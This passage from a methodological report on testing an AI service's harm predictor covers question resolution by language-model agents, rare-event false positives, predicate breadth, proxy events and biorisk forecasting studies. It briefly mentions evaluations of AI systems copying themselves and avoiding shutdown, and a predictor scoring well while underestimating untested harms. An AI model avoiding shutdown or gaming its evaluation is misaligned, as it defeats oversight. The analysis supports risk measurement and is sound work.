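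Two resolvers should each decide without seeing the other's conclusion or the predictor's estimate. If they knew that the predictor had assigned an answer a probability of one in 10 billion, they might look less hard for evidence supporting that answer. If the two disagree, a third resolver decides.

Each resolver should also give reasons that an opponent can check. Bosse and colleagues asked their AI resolvers for an argument that would convince somebody who had just lost money on the question and was looking for loopholes. The resolvers had to list their searches and name the step most likely to be wrong.

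Careful writing doesn't eliminate disputes. Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi put substantial human effort into their questions, yet Bosse and colleagues report that even professionally curated questions are often annulled or have their resolutions disputed. Many disputes arise because the literal wording differs from what the writer intended, as in the case of the battleship. Bosse and colleagues told their resolvers to follow the wording literally, which is safer for testing a predictor because a panel that can consider the writer's intention can also use it to excuse the predictor after the fact. If the literal wording produces a spurious "yes", the tester can record it as spurious and correct the wording for later requests.

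An appeal should be limited to the evidence and how the rules were applied, and the rules should stay fixed. Outside researchers or representatives of the victims should be able to challenge a "no". If only the company can appeal, it will challenge every "yes" and accept every "no", so appeals will correct errors only in its favor.

### Questions resolved by language models

Paying people to resolve thousands of questions is expensive. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, an expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. Their experiment mainly tested whether language models could write and resolve questions themselves.

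AI agents started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. They searched the web, proposed 14,073 rough questions and added resolution criteria. Other agents graded each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

In January 2026, three copies of the language model Gemini 3 Pro judged every question, one of them with different instructions from the other two. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, decided those. The system resolved 436 questions "yes" and 1,058 "no", and annulled five.

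An expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions. Besides the false "yes" already mentioned, the expert found one false "no" and two questions that the system had resolved but should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). They also estimate that about 4% of the questions needed to be annulled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

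The system annulled far too few questions. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, while the system annulled only five of the full 1,499, all five by Opus. The Gemini agents tended to accept a search result's summary without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. On one question about grants listed on a government website, they saw a recent update on the current page and resolved the question, whereas Opus either found that it couldn't verify the answer or retrieved archived copies of the page from the right months.

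The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. They wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because they relied on the absence of search results instead of working through the list.

Copies of one model provide only a limited check on each other because they are likely to share mistakes. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on about 100. A second automated resolver should at least be a different model with different instructions, and preferably use different sources.

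These results are encouraging for ordinary questions, of which about 29% resolved "yes". They don't show how the system would perform on questions where a "yes" is very rare.

### False positives among rare events

Suppose a tester has 10,000 questions about an event that happens in one case in 1,000, so there are ten real events. If the resolver finds all ten but wrongly records a "yes" in 1% of the other 9,990 cases, it adds about 100 false events. The record then contains about 110 events, of which only about 9% are real.

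A false-positive rate of 1% is plausible. If the 100 questions that the expert checked for Bosse and colleagues had the same mix of answers as the whole set, about 70 were true "no" cases, and the system got one of those wrong. One error is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it gives no reason to expect a rate far below 1%.

The same error rate has little effect on the record of a common event. If the event happened in 30% of the cases, there would be 3,000 real events and 70 false ones, so the recorded count would be about 2% too high. For the rare event, the recorded count is eleven times the true count. A predictor that correctly gave each case a probability of one in 1,000 would appear to underestimate the risk elevenfold, and adjusting the predictor to fit the record would make it less accurate.

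The remedy is to review every "yes". At 13 minutes each, 110 reviews take about 24 hours, compared with more than 2,100 hours for all 10,000 questions. If the reviewers caught 99 of the 100 false events, only one would remain beside the ten real events. If they used the same sources as the first resolver and caught only 80, 20 would remain. The reviewers should therefore check the original records.

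Reviewing the "yes" cases can't reveal events that the resolver missed, so the tester also has to sample the "no" cases. If a random sample of 300 contains no missed events, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1% on the share of "no" cases that are wrong. Among 9,890 "no" cases, there could still be about 99 missed events, ten times the number of real ones found. Random sampling can reveal that a resolver misses large numbers of events, but it can't show that the ten it found were the only ones.

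A better plan is to review every "no" case that shows signs of trouble, such as conflicting sources or disagreement between resolvers, and a random sample of the rest. The tester shouldn't choose the whole sample by the predictor's harm estimates, because that would steer reviewers away from requests the predictor wrongly rated as safe.

The event described by the service's own predicate is far rarer than one in 1,000. If a resolver judged the service's 10 million answers one by one, a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about ten false events a year, compared with an expected 0.1 real attacks. The panel should therefore start from attacks and work backwards. In a period with no qualifying attack, it can resolve every question "no" without reading any answers.

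An investigation of an attack should begin with the attackers' accounts and devices. Searching the logs for answers that resembled the plan would cover up to 50 million answers from five years. If one in a million harmless answers matched by mistake, the search would return about 50 of them.

### A checklist for the tester

Before the first answer goes out:

- Write down the event, the severity threshold, the place and the period, with start and end times and a time zone.
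- Give the text to someone who hasn't seen it, and ask what a clairvoyant would still need to know.
- Choose what "contributed" means, and name the records that could establish it.
- Check that those records will exist at the deadline and that the resolver will have access to them.
- Estimate what share of real contributions the resolver would trace, and adjust the refusal threshold.
- Write the rules for silence, conflicting sources, borderline cases and annulment.
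- Invent several attacks that satisfy the words but miss the point, and several that do the reverse, then revise the text.
- Appoint resolvers who don't answer to the company, and let both sides appeal.
- Arrange for the scoring to continue if the company closes.

When questions resolve:

- Hide the predictor's estimates from the resolvers.
- Review every "yes" against the original records.
- Review the doubtful "no" cases and a random sample of the others.
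- Publish the annulments, with reasons, next to the score.

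## Choosing between a narrow event and a broad one

The third draft of the service's predicate leaves out attacks that kill fewer than 1,000 people, however many they injure, and a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals for a month. The company could widen the predicate to include these harms, but people would then disagree more often about what counts. Narrowing it to one kind of weapon would leave out even more of the harms the company fears.

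Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the rigor-relevance trade-off. They found that in forecasting threats to human survival, questions with quick, objective answers are often of doubtful relevance, while the most relevant questions may take decades to settle.

### Coverage and agreement

*Coverage* is the share of the feared risk that a predicate includes. *Agreement* is how often independent resolvers reach the same answer from the same evidence. Here are four candidate predicates for the service.

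| Predicate | Coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A court convicts someone of killing at least 1,000 people with a chemical weapon and finds that they used the answer | Very low: omits other weapons, attackers who die and attacks that never reach a court | Very high: the resolver reads the judgment |
| 2. A chemical attack kills at least 1,000 people, and the panel finds that an attacker used the answer | Low: omits all other weapons | Fairly high: resolvers could dispute the panel's finding or the type of weapon |
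| 3. Any attack kills at least 1,000 people, and the panel makes the same finding (the third draft) | Moderate: omits smaller attacks, injuries and damage | Fairly high: resolvers could dispute the panel's finding |
| 4. The answer contributes to catastrophic harm | Nearly complete | Low: resolvers must decide what "catastrophic" and "contributes" mean |

The third predicate covers more than the second without reducing agreement among resolvers. They count deaths the same way whatever the weapon, and they no longer have to classify the weapon. Most of the drop in agreement occurs between the third predicate and the fourth, where vague words replace a number and a finding.

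An event can be defined quite specifically and still be hard to resolve. The astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. UnHerd, an online magazine, reported in 2021 that the bet was still unsettled. Covid-19 had killed millions by then, and scientists disagreed about whether a laboratory error had started the pandemic.

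A broad predicate can also resolve unambiguously if it doesn't mention a cause. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a blog post comparing public forecasts, includes a Metaculus question on whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% within any five-year period. Population figures are enough to resolve it, but a "yes" wouldn't show that an AI system contributed to the deaths.

Some feared outcomes aren't single events. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a catastrophe that develops as several harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power, make one another worse. Only the fourth predicate would cover such a catastrophe, and resolvers would struggle to say when it had happened or which answers had contributed.

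### From a narrow estimate to a broad one

If the narrow event is always also a case of the broad one, the tester can convert between their probabilities. Let r be the narrow event's share of the broad risk. Then

- P(broad) = P(narrow) / r

Suppose the company has somehow tested its estimates for the second predicate thoroughly, and a request has a 1 in 10 million probability of contributing to a chemical attack of that size. The request's risk under the third predicate is then 2 in 10 million if chemical attacks make up 50% of that risk, but 20 in 10 million if they make up only 5%.

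The refusal threshold of one in a million falls inside that range, at r = 10%. The service should answer the request if chemical attacks make up more than 10% of the broad risk and refuse it if they make up less. More testing of the narrow estimate can't settle this, because the uncertainty is now in r, which nobody has tested.

Past attacks might give a rough estimate of the ratio. If a historian finds 20 comparable attacks, two of them chemical, the observed share is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. The broad risk could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 8 in a million. Those attackers also had no AI system to consult, and one might help with some weapons more than others.

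The ratio also differs between requests. A chemical attack may account for nearly all the danger of a question about toxic chemicals, but it accounts for almost none of the danger of a question about the software that runs a power grid. The narrow estimate for the power grid question will therefore be close to zero however dangerous the request is. Dividing that estimate by an average ratio of 10% would make it ten times larger but still wouldn't show how dangerous the request is. An average ratio is useful only for converting the service's total narrow risk into a total broad risk.

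Refusing requests also changes the ratio. Suppose the average broad risk is one in a million and chemical attacks make up 10% of it. The company then concentrates its refusals on chemical attacks and cuts that part of the risk tenfold, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million. The rest of the risk stays at 9 in 10 million, so the broad risk is 9.1 in 10 million. If the tester still divides by the old ratio of 10%, the estimated broad risk is only 1 in 10 million, about nine times too low. The error would be larger if attackers switched to other weapons.

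### A good score on the wrong event

Suppose again that 100 requests a year each carry a true risk of one in 1,000. Twenty could lead to a chemical attack and 80 to other kinds of attack. A predictor trained on the second predicate estimates the risk at one in 1,000 for the 20 chemical requests and one in a billion for the other 80. All 100 estimates could be correct for the risk of a chemical attack, so the predictor would get an excellent score.

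If the company uses those estimates to decide which requests to refuse, it stops the 20 and answers the 80, so the expected number of attacks falls only from 0.1 to 0.08 a year. Making the threshold ten times lower wouldn't help, because the estimates for the 80 are a thousand times below the current threshold.

If the tester asks the predictor about the broad event but scores only the narrow one, the predictor can underestimate the other 80 risks without any penalty. The company may even encourage this by accident. If two versions of the predictor have the same narrow score, the company will probably prefer the one that refuses fewer requests, even if it refuses fewer because it underestimates the harms outside the test.

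A strong record on ordinary forecasting questions doesn't remove this concern either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but researchers still need to learn how that skill declines on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse.

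### "Or" clauses

A writer can also broaden a predicate by adding alternatives, such as "a million deaths or $100 billion in losses". For two alternatives A and B,

- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

A broad event that counts either of two harms is at least as probable as the more likely harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that kills at least a million people and a 10% chance of one that costs at least $100 billion, and any event that deadly would also be that expensive. The probability of the broad event is then 10%. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that fewer than a million people died.

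Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a definition of this kind with 272 experts. The study followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The experts rated 24 AI risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

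The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, covers ten kinds of harm. If a risk could cause several kinds, the experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached, so a risk counts as catastrophic if any one of the ten harms reaches that level. For example, a "total surveillance state" counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, assuming companies and governments took no additional measures. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, but the survey doesn't show how much of that is a risk of mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, perhaps financial loss because it is easy to quantify. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line. After a pilot, they raised the financial limit from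 $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year and would have counted as catastrophic without getting any worse.

MIT Sloan reports that the researchers advise against combining the 18 figures into one. Adding them up would give at least 180%, which can't be a probability. Treating the risks as independent would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes, but that is also wrong because the categories overlap.

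### Dollars per death

An "or" clause also implicitly equates a number of deaths with an amount of money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. In its forecasts of harm from AI-related incidents, $220 billion in damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. The institute warns that these are "not forecasts of deaths alone".

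Other definitions equate deaths and dollars at very different rates. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a question on a prediction market, counts a thousand deaths the same as $1 billion. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires 100 deaths or $1 billion. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a definition of a major AI-enabled terror event that uses thresholds from AI laws: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

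| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Manifold | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Metaculus | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Harvard Gazette | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

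A "yes" means something different under each definition, because the values in the last column vary by a factor of 20,000. At $100,000 per death, an event will often reach the financial limit long before the limit for deaths, while at $2 billion per death it is more likely to reach the limit for deaths first.

An event defined by monetary damage also needs rules for which losses count. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster* noted that the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had an effect of about $1 trillion on technology companies, and asked whether that would count as damage. Two of the questions in the comparison didn't explicitly exclude it.

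### Headline figures

The same experts can give very different probabilities for an AI disaster depending on how it is defined. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by then.

When two estimates come from different experts and define the event differently, readers can easily mistake the difference in wording for a difference in opinion. Saeri and colleagues compare the results of their Delphi study with forecasting tournaments that gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own figure for weapons and cyberattacks is 21%, which is 60 times the highest tournament figure. But one of the tournaments required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required one million and also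 counted financial losses. The gap therefore doesn't show that the Delphi experts were 60 times as worried.

These details are easily lost. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) includes the study's definition of "catastrophe" in the article but not in the headline. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That judgment applies here only if those frameworks define the word the same way.

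Definitions of the cause differ too. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a market on AI incidents in which helping a human develop weapons counts only if the AI takes part in the decisions. The harm that the service's company fears would therefore fall outside that market, and probably outside the Metaculus question, which requires a malfunction. The forecasters' 75% on that question, in an early copy, doesn't measure how dangerous the company's answers are.

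If the company wants to include injuries and damage, it should write and resolve a separate predicate for each. The predictor can still estimate the probability that at least one predicate comes true, and the service can use that estimate to decide whether to refuse a request. For example, three non-overlapping harms at 0.4 in a million each add up to 1.2 in a million, so the service would refuse a request that would pass if each harm were checked alone.

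### Nested predicates

Karger and colleagues recommend a mix of questions, some easy to resolve but of uncertain relevance, others clearly relevant but hard to resolve. The service could use nested predicates: a chemical attack that kills 1,000 people, any attack that kills 1,000, and any attack that kills or seriously injures 1,000. The predictor estimates all three for every request, and its estimates shouldn't fall as the event gets broader. Human forecasters sometimes break this rule. Traders on two small Manifold markets gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000.

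Nesting forces the predictor to state the ratio, so the tester can score it. Suppose the predictor gives a broad attack a probability of one in a million and says that 10% of that risk comes from chemical attacks. If a chemical attack follows, its logarithmic score is

- −ln(0.0000001) = −ln(0.000001) − ln(0.1) ≈ 13.8 + 2.3 = 16.1

The penalty is 13.8 for the broad estimate and 2.3 for the ratio. A predictor that put the ratio at 1% would instead get a ratio penalty of 4.6.

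The tester should score the possible outcomes as separate categories, such as no attack, a chemical attack and another kind of attack. Scoring each nested predicate as an independent question would count one chemical attack three times. Nested predicates work best when the broad event happens fairly often, because the tester can check the ratio only when that event happens.

### A panel with measured agreement

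The company could instead keep the fourth predicate, "the answer contributes to catastrophic harm", and let a panel decide what qualifies. Before relying on the panel, the tester should measure how much its members agree. Two of them could separately judge 100 invented cases, including many borderline ones.

Suppose each says "yes" in ten cases, but they agree on only five of those. They also agree on 85 "no" cases, so they agree 90% of the time, which sounds good. By chance alone, two people who each say "yes" 10% of the time would agree in 82% of cases. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

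- κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is poor for a decision this serious. At least one member said "yes" in 15 cases, but both did in only five. The panel should discuss the disputed cases, rewrite the predicate and repeat the exercise with new cases.

High agreement wouldn't prove the panel was right, because its members could share a mistake. Karger and colleagues call measures based on other people's judgments a "silver standard", and would trust them only if they also help predict objective outcomes. The tester could include some past cases in which firm evidence emerged later, and hide that evidence from the panel.

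The fourth predicate also makes the panel's work harder, because the panel can no longer start from a short list of deadly attacks. It first has to find the harms, including those nobody has connected to AI. A panel is therefore the better choice when the harm can't be reduced to counts, as in Bales's polycrisis, and when there are few enough cases to study each one closely.

### A broad predicate for refusals and a narrow one for tests

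For most services, it makes sense to use one predicate for refusing requests and others for testing the predictor. The predictor estimates the probability of the third predicate, the broad event, and the service refuses requests based on that estimate. The tester checks the predictor on narrower events, which are easier to resolve. The company then doesn't have to multiply a narrow estimate by an uncertain ratio, and disputes about the broad event don't affect the test.

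A predictor can do well when tested on a narrow event and still underestimate the probability of everything outside it. The tester can reduce this risk by using several narrow events from different parts of the broad event, and by keeping the choice of events secret from the people who train the predictor.

Suppose the tester divides possible attacks into ten kinds, and the predictor badly underestimates four of them. If everyone knows the test covers only chemical attacks, and the predictor handles those well, the test will never find the problem. If the tester secretly picks three kinds at random, the chance of missing all four weak ones is (6 × 5 × 4) / (10 × 9 × 8), or about 17%. With five kinds, the chance falls to about 2%. The tester should pick again for each new version of the predictor, because the company will learn from the results.

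These percentages are based on the assumption that a test on any one kind of attack would expose a bad predictor. Attacks that kill 1,000 people are too rare for such a test, whatever the weapon, so the tester will have to use smaller or earlier events instead.

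## Choosing proxy events and linking them to the harm

Smaller attacks of the same kind as the catastrophe can serve as *proxy events*. Other proxies come earlier on the path to an attack, such as a plot that police stop or a laboratory trial in which an AI system helps beginners do work that usually takes training.

To use proxy events, the tester breaks the path to the harm into stages and looks for an event at each stage whose outcome will be known within a year or two. For each event, the tester then estimates how probable the harm would be if the event happened, and how much that would change the harm estimate.

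### Stages and links

Suppose the service receives a request that looks routine but could help an attacker. Four things have to happen before the answer contributes to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Probability of the catastrophe once this stage is reached |
|---|---|---|
| The person asking intends a mass attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
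| The answer gets them past an obstacle in preparing it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| They go ahead with the attack | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| The attack kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 100 | 1 |

Each probability in the middle column is a link. Multiplying the four links gives a harm estimate of 1 in 10 million, so the service answers the request. The last column gives the *linking probability*, the probability of the catastrophe given the proxy event, which is the product of the links after that event.

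If the probability of each link is really twice the tester's estimate, the true risk is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times the estimate, or 1.6 in a million, and the service should have refused. A factor of two is a small error for such numbers, since hardly anyone could say whether one in 1,000 or one in 500 of the people who send such a request intend an attack.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of four links is independently too high or too low by a factor of two, with equal chances, the product is exactly right 38% of the time, wrong by a factor of four half the time, and wrong by a factor of sixteen one time in eight. But the errors often share a cause. A tester who underestimates what the AI system can do will probably underestimate how often it gets people past an obstacle, how many of them then go ahead, and how many succeed.

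The probability of each link also has to be conditional on all the earlier links. Perhaps one in 100 attempted mass attacks kills 1,000 people, but attackers who have used good advice to overcome an obstacle may do better than average. If so, using the average for the last link would make the estimate too low.

An attack can also happen by a path that isn't in the table, and the total risk is the sum over all the paths. If the tester's list covers only half of the risk, the estimate will be half what it should be, even if every link is perfect. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central limitation of current risk analysis for advanced AI is that analysts fail to anticipate many of the possible harms.

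### Events that resolve within two years

A proxy needs the same careful wording as a harm predicate. For the intent stage, the tester might ask whether prosecutors in ten named countries will charge at least five people this year with planning a mass attack, citing an AI system's answers as evidence. For the preparation stage, the tester could ask about the result of a controlled trial already under way. For the stage of going ahead, the tester could ask how many attempted attacks police will report.

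These events involve many people, whereas the predictor estimates the risk of one request at a time. Adding up the risks across requests makes the two comparable. If the answered requests carry an average risk of one in 100 million, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year. Suppose a plot that used an answer from the service has a 2% chance of ending in an attack that kills 1,000 people. The harm estimates then imply about five such plots a year, which investigators could count within a year or two.

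A proxy is a poor test of the company's predictor if the company can change the count through its own effort. For example, the number of users it bans for planning violence will rise if it hires more investigators, even if the number of dangerous users stays the same.

Even a well-written proxy question can narrowly exclude an event it was meant to cover. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether a government would restrict the release of an AI system. In 2026 a government directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it didn't meet the criterion because the models had already been released. Most people would still take the directive as evidence about how governments respond to dangerous models, so the tester should list such near misses beside the score.

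### How much a proxy would change the estimate

Let H be the harm and C the proxy event. A consistent predictor's estimates satisfy

- P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)

where P(H | C) is the linking probability. The present estimate is therefore an average of the two estimates the predictor would give after learning the answer. It follows that P(H | C) can't exceed P(H) / P(C), so an event that the predictor already thinks 50% likely can at most double its estimate of the harm.

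Suppose the tester has divided possible attacks into ten kinds, and the predictor gives one kind a 1% chance of happening this year with the service's help. Here are three possible proxies for such an attack.

| Chance of the proxy | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty it should remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 3% |

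The last column compares expected logarithmic scores, where lower is better. Without the proxy, the predictor's expected score on whether the attack will happen is 0.056. Finding out first whether the 10% proxy had happened would reduce it by about 9%, to 0.051. The rarest proxy would raise the risk fiftyfold if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, and its absence would barely change the predictor's estimate.

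All the numbers in the table come from the predictor. If a linking probability is badly wrong, the predictor will choose the wrong proxies, so the tester should also ask people who know the subject.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for getting proxies from such people. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might precede an outcome, each with a factor by which it would raise or lower the outcome's probability. In an invented medical example, vaccination halves a person's chance of infection, and exposure then multiplies it by 3.5.

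The study's final outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them in AI safety or AI governance, and three superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction and then looked for earlier events that would change it a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, though the interviewee could assume that earlier events in the tree had already happened. The usual plan was to follow one path through three dates, each with a stronger warning sign than the last, and to give a new probability of extinction at each step.

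A separate team turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria, and adjusted the thresholds where an event would otherwise have been almost certain or almost impossible. This division of labor seems sensible for a harm predictor too, since someone who knows how attackers work may have no experience writing such questions.

Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event did or did not happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which measures how much its answer should change a forecaster's view, weighted by how likely each answer is. They express it as a percentage of the maximum possible, so a question that revealed whether extinction will happen would score 100%.

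Researchers compared 13 of the new questions from the interviews with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few forecasters that this difference could have been chance.

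The values were low. The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3%. The best question for 2030, which scored 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The best popular question scored 0.28%. Interviews therefore produced far better proxies than the popular questions, but even the best would leave a forecaster with most of the original uncertainty.

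The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. The institute hopes to check from 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would. The group had only eight people, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less.

The experts in the study thought extinction was more than twice as likely with a warning event as without one. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary accepted that a warning would suggest AI was dangerous, but pointed out that it could also frighten governments and companies into acting, and so lower the risk. The same could happen at the service if police stop a plot and the company responds by refusing many more requests. The risk next year may then be lower than it was before the plot.

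### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Short-term questions could be more useful for settling disagreements than for changing one person's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, describes an attempt to use them this way with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, started with a median probability of 0.1%, while the 11 concerned participants, all experts in the subject, started with a median of 25%.

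For eight weeks in 2023, skeptics and concerned participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the median estimate was 0.12% among skeptics and 20% among concerned participants. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the gap.

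One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. Most of the disagreement had little to do with what would happen by 2030. The two sides agreed that AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking would probably exist by 2100 (90% and 88%), but disagreed about what would follow from it.

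Adding more questions wouldn't necessarily close the other 95% of the gap. If METR finds one dangerous capability, it is more likely to find others, so several questions may provide much of the same information. The institute didn't know how strongly the questions were correlated.

An attack that kills 1,000 people is much less speculative than existential catastrophe, and a tester can study past attacks, so the links between proxy events and the harm should be easier to agree on. But two experts who disagree about the service could still forecast every plot and trial result equally well and give probabilities for the harm that differ by a factor of 100.

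### A benchmark and a laboratory trial

Forecasts of biological risk provide the best worked example of a proxy that resolved. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Both groups then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which large language models (LLMs) had acquired certain capabilities by early 2026.

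The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. The quiet-year calculation near the start compared these two figures. The estimate rose by a similar amount for several other capabilities. One person could consistently hold both estimates only if they thought the capability had at most a 20% chance of arriving in time. The medians of a group don't have to obey this rule, but the experts did expect to wait, and most thought the capabilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

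Working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists on the test in April 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, AI had probably also reached a second of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The experts expected safeguards to work well. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if advanced models also had to be proprietary and protected against prompts that trick them into unsafe answers, and companies that make genetic material had to screen their customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The linking probability from an AI capability to an epidemic therefore depends heavily on the safeguards that companies and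 governments adopt, so a tester can't apply a probability estimated without those safeguards to a world that has them.

A few months after the benchmark result, evidence from a different kind of proxy conflicted with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices, run from June to August 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on laboratory tasks that together model part of the process of reconstructing a virus. In the group with LLMs, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

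Those percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval puts the success rate with the models between about a fifth of the internet-only rate and nearly three times it. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold improvement from the models of that summer, but it can't rule out a twofold one.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Their median forecasts were 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with LLMs. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while the virologists expected 30% and 40%. After 65 of the forecasters saw the result, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Fewer than half lowered their own estimates, and nine raised theirs.

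Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of the group with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of the group without them. The forecasters' median risk estimate rose to 0.7%, about twice the earlier figure. They therefore expected a fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success to go with only a twofold increase in the risk of an outbreak.

Forecasters who say they would raise their estimate fivefold if a proxy event happened may not do so when it does. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after the benchmark result was public, and the median was still 0.3%. If the earlier conditional forecasts had accurately predicted what people would believe after the result, the later median should have been much higher. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different, the later definition also counted $1 trillion of damage, and some safeguards were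 already in place. Still, it gives a reason to doubt the 1% estimate that comes from multiplying 0.3% by five for the benchmark and by two-thirds for the trial.

The two results are compatible because the benchmark tested whether a model could answer difficult written questions by itself, while the trial tested whether beginners could do the work with a model's help. Even if a model can explain how to fix an experiment, a beginner may not ask the right question, may misunderstand the answer, or may lack the manual skill to use it. An attacker who needs both knowledge and skill is limited by whichever the attacker has less of.

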